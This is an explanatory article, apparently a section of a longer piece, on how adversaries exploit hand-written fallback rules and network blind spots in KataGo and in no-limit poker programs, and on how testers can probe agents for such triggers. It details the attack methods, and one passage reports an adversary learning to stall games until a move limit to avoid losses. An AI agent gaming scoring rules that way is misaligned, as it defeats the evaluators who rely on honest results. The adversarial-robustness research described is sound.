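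Besides ending after two passes, games in these matches end once every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive group or pass-alive territory. FAR AI reports that games against the patched KataGo usually ended this second way. If only two passes could end a game, the ban would make games very long, because a patched player would have to keep placing stones in its opponent's territory for as long as that was legal.

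### Pass-alive groups and territory

KataGo's published rules (2021) define pass-alive territory as a region enclosed by pass-alive groups in which every point, or every point but one, touches one of those groups. The opponent may have stones in the region, but they can't live there. To live independently, they would need two eyes, which are separate empty spaces that they surround. No point of an eye can touch an enemy stone, and the region has at most one point that doesn't touch the pass-alive groups.

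To find pass-alive groups, a program could try out every series of moves the opponent might make while the owner passes, but that would take far too long. KataGo uses a method that David Benson published in 1976, which needs only the shape of the position. For Black it works like this:

1. List Black's chains (stones connected along the lines) and the regions between them that contain no black stones.
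2. Call a region vital to a chain if every empty point in the region touches that chain.
3. Strike out every chain that has fewer than two vital regions.
4. Strike out every region that touches a struck-out chain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The chains that remain are pass-alive.

A chain with two vital regions is safe because White has to fill both to capture it. The last stone in whichever region White fills first would have no liberties, so the move is illegal. According to KataGo's rules, the method needs a small adjustment under rules that let players capture their own stones.

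In one corner position, with letters for columns and numbers for rows, Black has stones on b1, d1, a2, b2, c2 and d2. They form one chain around two single empty points, a1 and c1. Both points are vital to the chain, so the chain is pass-alive and the points are pass-alive territory. If Black filled a1, the chain would be left with only c1, and White could surround the chain and capture it by playing c1. The patch's second step prevents this mistake.

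Without the stone on b2, Black has three chains: a2 alone, b1 alone, and the other three stones together. Only b1 still has two vital regions. The first round strikes out the other two chains, which also eliminates both regions. The second round strikes out b1, so nothing in the corner is pass-alive. A Go player would still consider the corner safe, because Black can connect at b2 as soon as White comes close. The patched KataGo can't pass on that basis and has to keep playing until its walls are solid.

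### What the patch fixed and what it cost

In a test separate from the 1,600 games mentioned earlier, the passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched KataGo. None of the simple scripts did well against the patched program either, even when it played without search, and only the mirror player occasionally won.

Wang and colleagues also measured how the patch affected ordinary play. Against an unpatched copy, the patched KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games when neither side searched and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. They call the two about equally strong, which is fair, but the patched version is probably slightly weaker. A score that low would occur in less than 1% of such matches between equal players, and it corresponds to a rating difference of roughly 30 Elo points.

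The ban does little harm under area scoring because a needless move inside a player's own area doesn't change the score, and a hopeless stone in the opponent's area usually doesn't either. Under territory scoring, the other common method, such moves could each lose a point. Wang and colleagues mention that the patched program also frustrates human opponents by playing on when a game is clearly decided.

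### Why a seki defeats the patch

In a typical seki, the two groups share two empty points and have no other liberties. A player who fills one of these points leaves their own group with a single liberty, and the opponent captures it by playing on the other. Both players should therefore pass once the rest of the board is finished.

The patch does not allow this. Neither group in the seki is pass-alive, because an opponent who could move twice in a row would capture it. The shared points are therefore not pass-alive territory, and KataGo may not pass while any of them is a legal move. The game does not end automatically either, since that requires every point on the board to be pass-alive. KataGo can use up harmless moves elsewhere while its opponent passes, but eventually only the seki is left and it must play there, a situation chess players call zugzwang.

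Even a little search stopped the passing attack, but more search doesn't solve this problem. The search can correctly find that passing is best, but the patch then removes the pass. The search also doesn't seem to detect the problem as the game heads into a seki. The patch removes passes only after the search ends, so the lines KataGo examines can still include passes that it won't be allowed to make.

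Wang and colleagues give an example with Black to move. There is a seki in the bottom-left corner, and neither side can capture anything else unless the other blunders. Both versions of KataGo play Black with 128 visits. The unpatched version passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version plays on one of the two shared points in the seki, and White plays on the other, captures the black stones and wins by 25.5 points.

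The paper gives only the margins. The totals below are a reconstruction based on the assumptions that the shared points are the only neutral ones and that White has the usual 6.5 points of komi.

| KataGo's choice as Black | Black | White, with komi | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes (unpatched) | 187 | 178.5 | Black wins by 8.5 |
| Plays in the seki (patched) | 171 | 196.5 | White wins by 25.5 |

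On this count, Black loses the 16 points its stones occupied, and White gains those 16 plus the two shared points. One move that KataGo's search had rejected changes the result by 34 points.

### An adversary that builds sekis

Wang and colleagues found this weakness by accident while training an adversary against the patched program. They started the adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, so it had already learned some Go, though from less than 1% as much data as the victim. The adversary learned to set up sekis like the one above and consistently beat the patched KataGo, but it lost to the unpatched version.

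This comparison closely fits the earlier definition of an exploit. The two agents have the same network and search and differ only in whether they have the rule. The adversary triggers the rule with legal moves, and the agent with the rule does worse.

The adversary's losses to the unpatched program are weak evidence by themselves, because these adversaries often do badly against any version of KataGo they did not train on. The worked position is more convincing because the board and the number of visits are the same with and without the patch, so the patch must be what turns the win into a loss.

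The paper does not report how often either side won, how many games they played, how much search the victim used or how long the adversary trained. It therefore shows that training can find an exploit for the patch, but not how reliable the exploit is. It also does not report how often sekis arise in ordinary games. Sekis may account for part of the 30 Elo points, but nobody has checked this.

The adversary's starting network probably affected which weakness it found, since another adversary trained from random weights against the same patch found a completely different one. Building a seki, in which groups survive without two eyes, is presumably easier for a network that has already learned something about which groups live.

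### A weakness that remains without the patch

The adversary that started from random weights became the cyclic adversary, which wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. It first places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. It then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures it before KataGo responds to the threat.

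In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary began the inner group on move 20 and started the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have saved its stones until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In these games KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game, and it often does not predict the loss until one move before the capture.

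The table compares the three adversaries against KataGo with and without the patch.

| Adversary | KataGo's visits | Result against unpatched KataGo | Result against patched KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | no search | won 1,047 of 1,048 | lost all 1,000 |
| Seki | not given | lost | won consistently |
| Cyclic | no search | won all 1,000 | won all 1,048 |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | won 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) | won 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |

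The patch did not cause the weakness that the cyclic adversary exploits. That adversary trained against the patched program, but it did slightly better with the patch removed, as the last row shows. The seki adversary, however, stopped winning without the patch.

KataGo contains plenty of other hand-written code, so even with one rule switched off, another could still be responsible. Results against other programs are better evidence. Without any further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs with their own code. These win rates are low, but an amateur can beat this adversary, and the best humans almost never beat those programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server and also beat it after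 giving it nine extra stones at the start.

Tests with small changes to the board suggest that the weakness lies in the network itself. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and altered one or two stones to break it without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the original and altered boards very differently. Wu suggested that such networks have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves, which rarely occur in normal games.

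Search helps much less against the cyclic adversary than it did against the passing attack. The cyclic adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search each one with a billion. It chose a losing move every time. But training the adversary took a lot of computation, about 14% of what had gone into KataGo and more than a hundred times what the passing adversary needed.

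### Training against the ring attack

No single line of code causes the ring weakness, so Wu tried to remove it through training. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with rings. He chose these positions by hand and included pairs in which the same ring had different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary won only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search. After further training against the newer networks, the adversary won 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

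*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was Wu's continuing work. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a Go program trained from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the trouble with large rings.

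| Defended program | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not listed | 78% |

Each row shows one adversary, and all four won by capturing rings. The transformer result shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from the self-play training these programs share, because a program that only plays itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions. But their transformer was weaker than KataGo and had far less training, and they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

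The defences worked against the attacks they had trained on. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of the new adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the win rate of one had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But after only 293 more days of training on one V100 graphics processor, an adversary from the previous year became the one that won 75%. Its rings were larger and more oblong. Humans would see these variations as nearly the same trick, with the same easy answer, but KataGo seems to learn them one at a time.

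The nine rounds also weakened ordinary play. The resulting program lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo with both using 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The ban on passing lowered KataGo's rating by about 30 points. It also completely blocked the attack it targeted and needed no training, but this was possible only because someone could state exactly what KataGo should stop doing. Nobody has written a similar rule for recognizing when a ring is in danger.

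Tseng and colleagues also mention another group's network that combines both designs, which held up better on ring positions but was still vulnerable. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, so their figures may not apply to those. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original attack's win rate of over 97% and adds no new Go results.

### The gift attack

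One of the new adversaries did not use rings. Tseng and colleagues started its training from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to use them, hoping it would find a different attack. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play, but its win rate fell faster than that of the cyclic adversaries as KataGo searched more.

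This adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both by playing a single stone. KataGo could normally capture that stone in return, but this would restore the board to how it was before KataGo added its stone, and most rules of Go forbid repeating an earlier position. The adversary arranges the surrounding stones so that, when KataGo can't recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

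The ban on repetition is a rule of Go that applies to both players, so it is not one of KataGo's fallback rules. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule makes illegal. Even if the recapture had been legal, the gift would not have helped KataGo. Wu later found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, which suggests that KataGo had been making this mistake for some time before an adversary found it.

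### Stalling until the move limit

Tseng and colleagues kept using the ban on passing in training. They switched it on whenever the victim used fewer than 100 visits, so that new adversaries would not rediscover the passing trick. This made games long enough to trigger another fallback rule, under which KataGo's training software stops a game after 1,600 moves and scores the board as it stands. The researchers lowered this limit to 900 moves to save computation.

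Before it found its gift strategy, the gift adversary learned to reach the limit through long ko fights, in which the players take turns capturing single stones and making threats elsewhere. At one stage, 59% of its training games ended at the limit. The researchers worried that it might be stalling in positions that it would win if the game stopped there but lose if play continued. They did not report checking this.

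The researchers instead changed the rule so that a game that reached the limit counted as a loss for the adversary, worth −1. The share of such games fell to 22%. The penalty may have been too small, because training also took the margin into account and losing the whole board was worth about −1.35. When they set the value of a stalled game to −1.6, the share fell to zero.

The new rule would also have been exploitable if both sides had been learning. A losing player could have dragged the game out to 900 moves and been credited with a win. The victim in these games was a frozen copy of KataGo, so it could not learn to do this.

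### KataGo's other hand-written options

Several of KataGo's ordinary settings also take effect when a specific condition is met. Tseng and colleagues switched on two of them, conservativePass and antiMirror, in the victim to bring training closer to their test matches. A third controls when KataGo resigns. None of the attacks described here depends on these three settings.

The conservativePass option matters mainly when the opponent has just passed, so that a pass by KataGo would end the game. With the option on, KataGo does not assume that its pass will end the game, which is useful on servers that may score the board differently. An opponent can trigger this behavior at any time by passing, and KataGo may then play on where a second pass would have won at once. The option does not prohibit passing, however, so in a seki KataGo can still make the pass that the researchers' patch forbids.

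When an opponent copies KataGo's moves on the opposite side of the board, the antiMirror option makes KataGo favor moves that are awkward to copy. An opponent could copy for a while to switch the option on and then stop, but would gain only if those moves were clearly worse than KataGo's usual ones. The mirror script that occasionally beat the patched KataGo is poor evidence that this exploit works, because it may never have triggered the option. The script reflected moves across a diagonal, while human players who mirror normally reflect them through the centre.

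KataGo resigns when its estimated chance of winning stays below a set threshold for several turns in a row. To exploit this rule, an opponent would need a position that KataGo wrongly evaluates as lost, whereas the ring attack relies on positions that it wrongly evaluates as won. In one ring-attack game, KataGo's estimate swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272. If a single low estimate were enough to trigger resignation, KataGo might have resigned too soon, and waiting several turns reduces that risk. In the expert's own win over KataGo at 100,000 visits, the program resigned on move 210, when its ring could no longer escape.

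## Poker programs and bets they were not built for

Programs for no-limit poker had a fallback rule called action translation. When an opponent bet an amount for which the program had no strategy, the program responded as if the opponent had bet a similar amount that its strategy covered. An opponent could trigger this rule in almost any hand, whereas KataGo's settings for resigning and for mirrored moves take effect only in special circumstances.

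Most of the research concerns two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Before each deal, one player puts a fixed bet called the big blind into the pot, and the other puts in half as much. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear over four betting rounds. Players can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their remaining chips. If neither folds, the better five-card hand wins the pot.

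### Why programs learned only a few bet sizes

A chess program can work out its move from the position and its history. In poker, the right move also depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, which in turn depends on how the opponent would have played other cards earlier in the hand. For years, the designers of the strongest poker programs therefore computed a strategy for the whole game in advance. They aimed for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching to another. When one player's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy.

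The full game of no-limit poker was far too large for this. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) counts more than 10^160 decision points in the version that programs play at the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Limit poker, where the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 10^14, and even that game took over 900 years of processor time to solve.

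Designers shrank the game in two ways. Card abstraction groups hands of similar strength, and the program plays every hand in a group the same way. Action abstraction leaves out most bet sizes, and a common version allowed only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all in (bet everything). Choosing the sizes was difficult because designers can't easily tell which actions to include before they have solved the game, and they can't solve it without leaving some out, as Brown and Sandholm explain in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*.

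The program could keep to its few sizes when it bet, but the opponent could bet any amount. The stored strategy did not cover play after an unlisted bet, so a program with no rule for such bets would have had no move. A fair test therefore compares translation with a proper response to the actual bet.

### What rounding costs

Suppose a program has strategies for half-pot and pot-sized bets, and rounds any other bet to the nearer of the two. Take the pot as 1 and let the opponent bet b. Ignoring later rounds, a caller pays b for a chance to win 1 + b, so calling pays when the chance of winning is greater than

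b ÷ (1 + 2b)

This is 25% for a half-pot bet and 33.3% for a pot-sized one. If the opponent bets 0.74, the program rounds down and calls with hands that win 25% of the time, though the real bet requires 29.8%. With a hand that wins 27% of the time, the average result of calling is

0.27 × 1.74 − 0.73 × 0.74 ≈ −0.07

Each such call therefore loses about 0.07 of the pot compared with folding.

At 0.76 the program makes the opposite error, rounding up and folding hands it should call with. A simplified model, in which the bettor always has either the best hand or a worthless one, shows how the bettor can exploit both errors. At equilibrium, the other player calls a bet of b times the pot with probability 1 ÷ (1 + b), which is just often enough to make bluffs break even.

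| Real bet | Bet the program responds to | How often it calls | How often it should call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.5 | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| 0.76 | 1 | 50% | 56.8% |

The bettor can bet 0.74 with the best hand and 0.76 with a worthless one. Bets with the best hand then win an average of 0.49 from the program's calls instead of 0.43, and each bluff gains 0.12 instead of nothing. A human opponent might eventually notice that the larger bets were always bluffs, but the program's fixed strategy doesn't change.

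The error also grows from one round to the next. When the program calls a bet of 0.74 times the pot but treats it as a half-pot bet, it plays on as if the pot had doubled, although the pot is now 2.48 times its old size. After three such rounds, the pot is about 15 times its original size, but the program plays as if it were 8 times.

### An opponent that ignored its cards

In *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (2009), Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron measured how much an opponent could win from this kind of rounding, which they called hard translation. Their program had only the four common actions. Like several competition programs, it compared bets by ratio instead of by difference, so the border between two sizes was the square root of their product. Between half the pot and the full pot, that border is 0.71 of the pot, so an opponent of such a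 program would bet 0.70 instead of 0.74.

The program had no bet size between the pot and all-in. This left a large gap, because players started each hand with $1,000 and the big blind was $2. If the pot was $10 and each player had $995 left, the program treated a bet of $99 as a bet of $10.

Schnizlein and colleagues wrote an opponent that ignored its own cards. It called until the first three public cards were out, and after that it folded if the program bet. Otherwise it made the largest bet that the program would treat as pot-sized, and in the next round the smallest bet that the program would treat as all-in. By then the pot was much larger than the program's strategy assumed, so the program folded too often. The opponent won $27 a hand, or more than 13 big blinds. In the previous year's competition, the winner, which used hard translation, had beaten the runner-up by only $0.22 a hand.

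Another opponent played the program's own strategy with different bet sizes. It bet as much as the rounding allowed with the best quarter of its hands and as little as possible with the rest, and won $5.42 a hand. An opponent can do this without the program's code. Schnizlein and colleagues report that they could usually work out a program's rounding rule within 100 hands by observing which bets it treated alike.

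The weakness could go unnoticed in ordinary matches. Two other opponents bet 75% or 125% of the pot without trying to exploit the rounding, and the results against them were within about a cent of even.

### Choosing at random between two sizes

Schnizlein and colleagues proposed soft translation, which chooses at random between the nearest listed sizes above and below the real bet. For a bet b between b₁ and b₂, the choice is in the proportions

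(b₁/b − b₁/b₂) to (b/b₂ − b₁/b₂)

If an opponent bets 0.75 of the pot and the nearest sizes the program knows are 0.5 and 1, the rule gives those sizes weights of 0.167 and 0.25. The program therefore treats the bet as half-pot 40% of the time and as a full-pot bet the other 60%. Against this rule, the opponent that ignored its cards lost $5.66 a hand, and the one that varied its bets won only $1.50 a hand.

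They also tested both rules in Leduc hold'em, a six-card game small enough for them to compute exploitability directly. Soft translation did better in all 16 comparisons, across eight sets of bet sizes and both seats. But in one seat, the four-action program still lost $0.92 a hand to a perfect opponent, down from $1.44, with each player starting with $12.

Their Leduc figures also show that adding a bet size doesn't always help. When a program that could bet twice the pot or go all in also learned to make pot-sized bets, its average exploitability over the two seats rose under both rules. Ganzfried and Sandholm describe a case in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* where a program does better when its abstraction includes some poor actions and leaves out some optimal ones.

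That work, from 2013, also found the earlier translation rules highly exploitable and proposed a replacement, the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Let A and B be the nearest listed sizes below and above a bet x, all as fractions of the pot. The program treats x as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) ÷ ((B − A)(1 + x))

and otherwise as B. For x = 0.75 between 0.5 and 1, this is 0.375 ÷ 0.875, or about 0.43.

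The formula fits the simplified model above, where the correct calling rates are 1 ÷ (1 + A) for one listed bet and 1 ÷ (1 + B) for the other. The formula mixes them so that the overall rate is correct for the real bet:

0.43 × 0.667 + 0.57 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57 = 1 ÷ 1.75

The sudden change between 0.74 and 0.76 disappears, because f falls only from 0.45 to 0.41. The program can still misplay individual hands. Against a bet of 0.74, it calls with its 27% hand about 45% of the time, so it loses an average of 0.03 of the pot instead of 0.07.

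Ganzfried and Sandholm also set out conditions that a translation rule should meet, and found that most earlier rules broke some of them. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, mentions one property that the best earlier rules lacked: a small change in A or B changes the probabilities only slightly. This property is useful because designers often choose the listed sizes by judgement.

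The formula has other sensible properties. It always treats a bet of A as A and a bet of B as B, and in between, a larger bet is always less likely to count as A. It has no sharp border for an opponent to exploit. It also measures all bets relative to the pot, so doubling all the stakes changes nothing. By contrast, the hard rule that Schnizlein and colleagues tested had sharp borders, and it counted a check (declining to bet) as a bet of one chip, so the border between a check and a pot-sized bet depended on what a chip was worth.

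According to Ganzfried, another mapping meets the same conditions but is still very exploitable in several games, so meeting them does not make a rule safe. The pseudo-harmonic mapping's protection took little away from its performance, since Ganzfried and Sandholm found that it did about as well as the older rules against programs from the 2012 competition.

### Local best response

Nobody could compute a perfect opponent for full no-limit hold'em, so Lisý and Bowling built an approximate one called local best response. It plays real hands against a program and can query the program's strategy for any cards. It works as follows:

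1. It starts by treating every pair of private cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would act that way with those cards. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
3. For each bet it is considering, it works out how often the program would fold and which hands the program would still hold if it didn't.
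4. It estimates the value of each option on the assumption that nobody bets again, and picks the best. If every option is worth less than zero, it folds.

When there is no bet to call, betting an amount a into a pot P is worth

F × P + (1 − F) × (w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × a)

where F is the probability that the program folds and w is the chance of beating the hands that don't fold. Suppose the pot is 10, a bet of 10 makes the program fold 60% of the time, and the bettor beats the remaining hands 20% of the time. The bet is worth 4.4. If the bettor would win 30% of the time by checking to the end, checking is worth only 3, so the method bluffs.

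The method plays legal poker, so its average winnings can't exceed those of a perfect opponent and are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. That bound can be much too low because the method looks only one action ahead and tends to make large bets too early. It usually won far more when the researchers limited it to checking or calling in the first two rounds and let it choose its own actions in the last two.

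Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs: the 2013 and 2014 versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. The 2016 winner was not tested because its designers could not take part before the paper's deadline. The researchers also tested a program that distinguished every card but had only the four common actions. The table shows how many big blinds per hand local best response won when it chose its own actions only in the last two rounds.

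| Program | Using pot-sized and all-in bets | Using the program's own bet sizes | Using 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4.04 | 4.74 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3.85 | 4.79 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4.02 | sizes unknown | 3.76 |
| Act1 2016 | 2.60 | sizes unknown | 3.30 |
| Full-card program | −0.54 | −0.54 | 2.40 |

A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand, and all four competition programs lost more than four times that much. Their matches against one another did not reveal this weakness, because the margin in every match among the top three programs of 2016 was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand.

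Unlisted bet sizes account for little of these losses. They added 0.32 big blinds, about 6% of the total, to the 2013 Hyperborean's loss and nothing to the 2014 version's. Act1 lost 0.71 big blinds more to the wider choice of bets, but Lisý and Bowling did not know which bet sizes Act1 used, so it may have had strategies for some of the added bets. They attribute most of the losses to card abstraction.

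These figures may understate what an opponent could gain from translation. A method that looks only one action ahead can't plan to inflate the pot in one round and profit in the next, as the card-blind opponent did. Errors from card abstraction also gave the method an easier way to win.

The full-card program doesn't have those errors. When both sides could use only the four listed actions, a perfect opponent won 0.09 big blinds per hand from it. Local best response won 2.40 with 56 bet sizes, so nearly all of that came from bets the program had no strategy for. It won 1.85 with only a handful of unlisted sizes. Soft translation reduced the 2.40 loss to 1.98, still more than twice what the program would lose by folding every hand. This program played with half the usual number of chips, so its losses aren't directly comparable with those of the others.

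### Claudico's misread pots

Claudico used the randomised formula against four leading professionals, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, over 80,000 hands in Pittsburgh from 24 April to 8 May 2015. Noam Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm built the program at Carnegie Mellon University, and its predecessor had won the 2014 computer competition. Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, report that the program took more than a million core-hours of computation.

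The professionals won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reports that Li won 529,033 chips and Les lost 80,482. Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* calls the match a statistical draw, while Ganzfried calls it a relatively decisive win for the humans. Both describe the same result, which was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

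Two of Claudico's worst hands came from translation. In the first, it held an ace and a four of the same suit and folded after putting in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. The mapping had read an opponent's raise as a smaller one, so Claudico was following a strategy for a hand in which it had put in only about 7,000. Ganzfried says that calling required about a 25% chance of winning, which fits a call for all its remaining chips:

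10,000 ÷ 40,000 = 25%

If Claudico had put in only 7,000, the same call would have cost 13,000 and required a 32.5% chance of winning to break even. Claudico would have won about a third of the time against the opponent's pair of nines.

In the second hand, Claudico had a pair and four cards to a flush. It folded to an all-in bet after putting in about three-quarters of its chips, although a call needed to win only about one time in eight to break even. Earlier in the hand, the opponent had raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the abstraction, and the mapping treated the raise as a call, which it had only about a 3% chance of doing.

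Randomising replaced a predictable error with an occasional large one. Opponents could not tell when a bad misreading would occur, but they could keep making bets that might cause one. Ganzfried went through the logs of both hands with Polk, who agreed that the folds would have been reasonable if the pots had been as small as the strategy assumed. Polk seems to have considered this Claudico's biggest weakness. Ganzfried warns that such errors can add up against players who try to exploit them, but he doesn't estimate how many chips Claudico lost to them.

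He also argues that a better formula would not be enough. Any manageable list of bet sizes leaves gaps, and a program that misjudges the pot size carries the error into later rounds. Some University of Alberta programs used another fallback rule to bring the pot back to a size their strategy covered, making a bet they would otherwise have rejected.

Claudico avoided this problem in the last betting round, where it computed a new strategy during play and used the real pot size. Polk thought Claudico played best in that round. This is only suggestive evidence that translation hurt its play in earlier rounds, because the new strategy was also more precise in other ways.

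### Solving for the actual bet

Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's next program, used this approach in more of the game. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus started with a precomputed strategy called the blueprint. When play reached a later part of the hand, it solved a more detailed version of what remained. If the opponent then made an unlisted bet, Libratus could set up and solve a new problem that began right after that bet, with the real amount in the pot. It could do this again after the next unlisted bet, so the method is called nested solving.

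Solving the rest of a hand separately from the earlier play can produce a weak strategy when information is hidden. Ganzfried illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the second player moves without seeing the first player's choice. If the solver models the first player as choosing each option a third of the time, every reply has the same value, so it may output a strategy of always playing rock. The first player can then switch to paper and win every time. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, show that this method can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games, though it worked well for Claudico in practice.

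To prevent this, nested solving adds the condition that the new strategy should leave the opponent no better off for making the unlisted bet than for choosing a listed action (*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, 2018). In practice the solutions are approximate and depend on the quality of the blueprint, so the opponent may still gain some advantage from unlisted bets.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) reports that solving for the actual bet performed significantly better than translation, and calls its solving techniques a key component of Libratus. In 2017, Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in 20 days. Digital Trends quotes Sandholm as saying that no AI had previously beaten the best humans at this game. Two of the four, Kim and Les, had also played Claudico, but comparing the two matches doesn't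 show how much dropping translation helped, because other parts of the program had changed too.

Libratus played the early part of each hand from its precomputed blueprint, where it presumably still had to treat some unlisted bets as listed ones. In 2018, *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* presented a method that looks only a limited distance ahead. This made it practical to solve for the actual bet even early in a hand, without a precomputed strategy or translation.

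Real-time solving has since reached commercial software. Poker Skill's *Public-Belief Real-Time Search for Production Poker AI* (2026) describes a program that starts from a blueprint, estimates which cards the opponent may hold, and runs a limited search before recommending a move. This is the vendor's own account, and there appear to be no independent tests of how the program handles unusual bets. A search avoids translation only if it starts from the actual bet, and programs without the computing time for this still need a rule for unlisted amounts.

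## Ways to test an agent for triggers

Günes spotted Rybka's trigger during a match, Nakamura found his by trial and error, and researchers exposed KataGo's early passes by training an attacker. The methods a tester can use to find a trigger before an opponent does depend on the tester's access to the agent. A developer can read the code. An outsider with a copy of the program can set up positions and change settings, but someone who can reach the agent only on a server can do little more than play it.

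### Reading the code

A tester who has the code can list every override and every fixed number that affects the choice of move. The list should also include the harness's rules, because a move limit or a penalty for illegal moves can decide a game. For each entry, the tester notes the condition, the response and whether an opponent could cause the condition, then searches for positions that meet it.

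The transformer chess player's rule of valuing a repetition at 50% makes a good example. Let r be the network's percentage for the repeating move, s its percentage for the next best move, and t the accurate percentage for that second move. The rule changes the program's choice when

r > s > 50

and the change does harm when t is below 50. A tester could run the network over a large collection of games, keep the positions where a repetition is possible and the inequality holds, and use a long Stockfish search to estimate t.

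A tester can find the positions where a fixed number, such as the draw score, decides the move by running the program twice over the same positions with different values, for example 0 and −0.2, and collecting those where the move changes. There is no single trigger condition to search for, because the program uses the number in every comparison.

Reading the code covers hand-written rules more thoroughly than any other method, but it doesn't reveal habits stored in a network's weights. KataGo, for example, kept passing too early even with its friendlyPassOk option off. Reading the code can also miss places where it doesn't do what its author intended. A list of Deep Blue's intended rules would not have included the bug behind its 44th move.

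### Changing only the counter

A tester who can set up positions doesn't need the code to find out whether an agent reacts to the fifty-move counter. The board stays the same while the counter changes:

1. Choose a position where a rule about draws might matter, such as the one before Rybka's 109th move against Zappa. Rybka could shuffle its pieces or push one of two pawns, and either push lost a pawn.
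2. Make the agent repeatable. Use one processor thread, a fixed number of visits and no opening book, and clear its stored results before each run.
3. Run it with the counter at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, then at every value from 90 to 99. Keep the move number at 109 throughout, so that all these counts are possible.
4. Record the chosen move, its score and whether it resets the counter.
5. If the choice flips from a quiet move to a reset, try the values in between to find where.
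6. Repeat the runs with a control position, in which the counter should make no difference.
7. Play on from the flip with both moves against a strong opponent, to see whether the reset costs anything.

The timing of the flip is a clue to its cause. A program with a plain draw score gains nothing by giving up a pawn until its search reaches the draw, so the flip should come late. Stockfish's shrinking score can make a small concession attractive much earlier.

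King and rook against a bare king, with the rook's side to move, is a good control. The win takes at most 16 moves, or 31 single moves, so it can be completed in time from any count up to 69. An agent that scores the position lower at 60 than at 0 is reacting to the count itself. This test could settle the question that Brausch's game left open, because the kings would not move.

Many networks also receive the last few positions as input. If those positions include a capture two moves earlier, a count of 97 is impossible, and the network may respond to the contradiction. For such an agent, the tester should supply the same run of quiet moves each time and start the counter at 8 instead of 0.

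The method also works in other games. In poker, the tester can keep the cards the same and increase the opponent's bet from 0.70 to 0.80 of the pot to look for a point where the agent starts rounding the bet to a different size. In Go, the tester can keep the board the same and change the opponent's last move from a distant stone to a pass.

If changing only the counter changes the agent's move, the agent's choice in that position depends on the counter. This result doesn't establish whether a programmer wrote the rule or the network learned it, or whether an opponent could reach the position in a game.

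### Switching the rule off

A tester who can disable a suspected rule can use attacks to check whether the rule makes the agent vulnerable. The tester trains or selects some attacks against the agent with the rule and others against the agent without it, then plays every attack against both versions. A full set of results is available for the ban on passing that Wang and colleagues added to KataGo, with KataGo playing without search.

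| Attack | Wins with the ban on | Wins with the ban off |
|---|---|---|
| Passing adversary, trained with the ban off | 0 of 1,000 | 1,047 of 1,048 |
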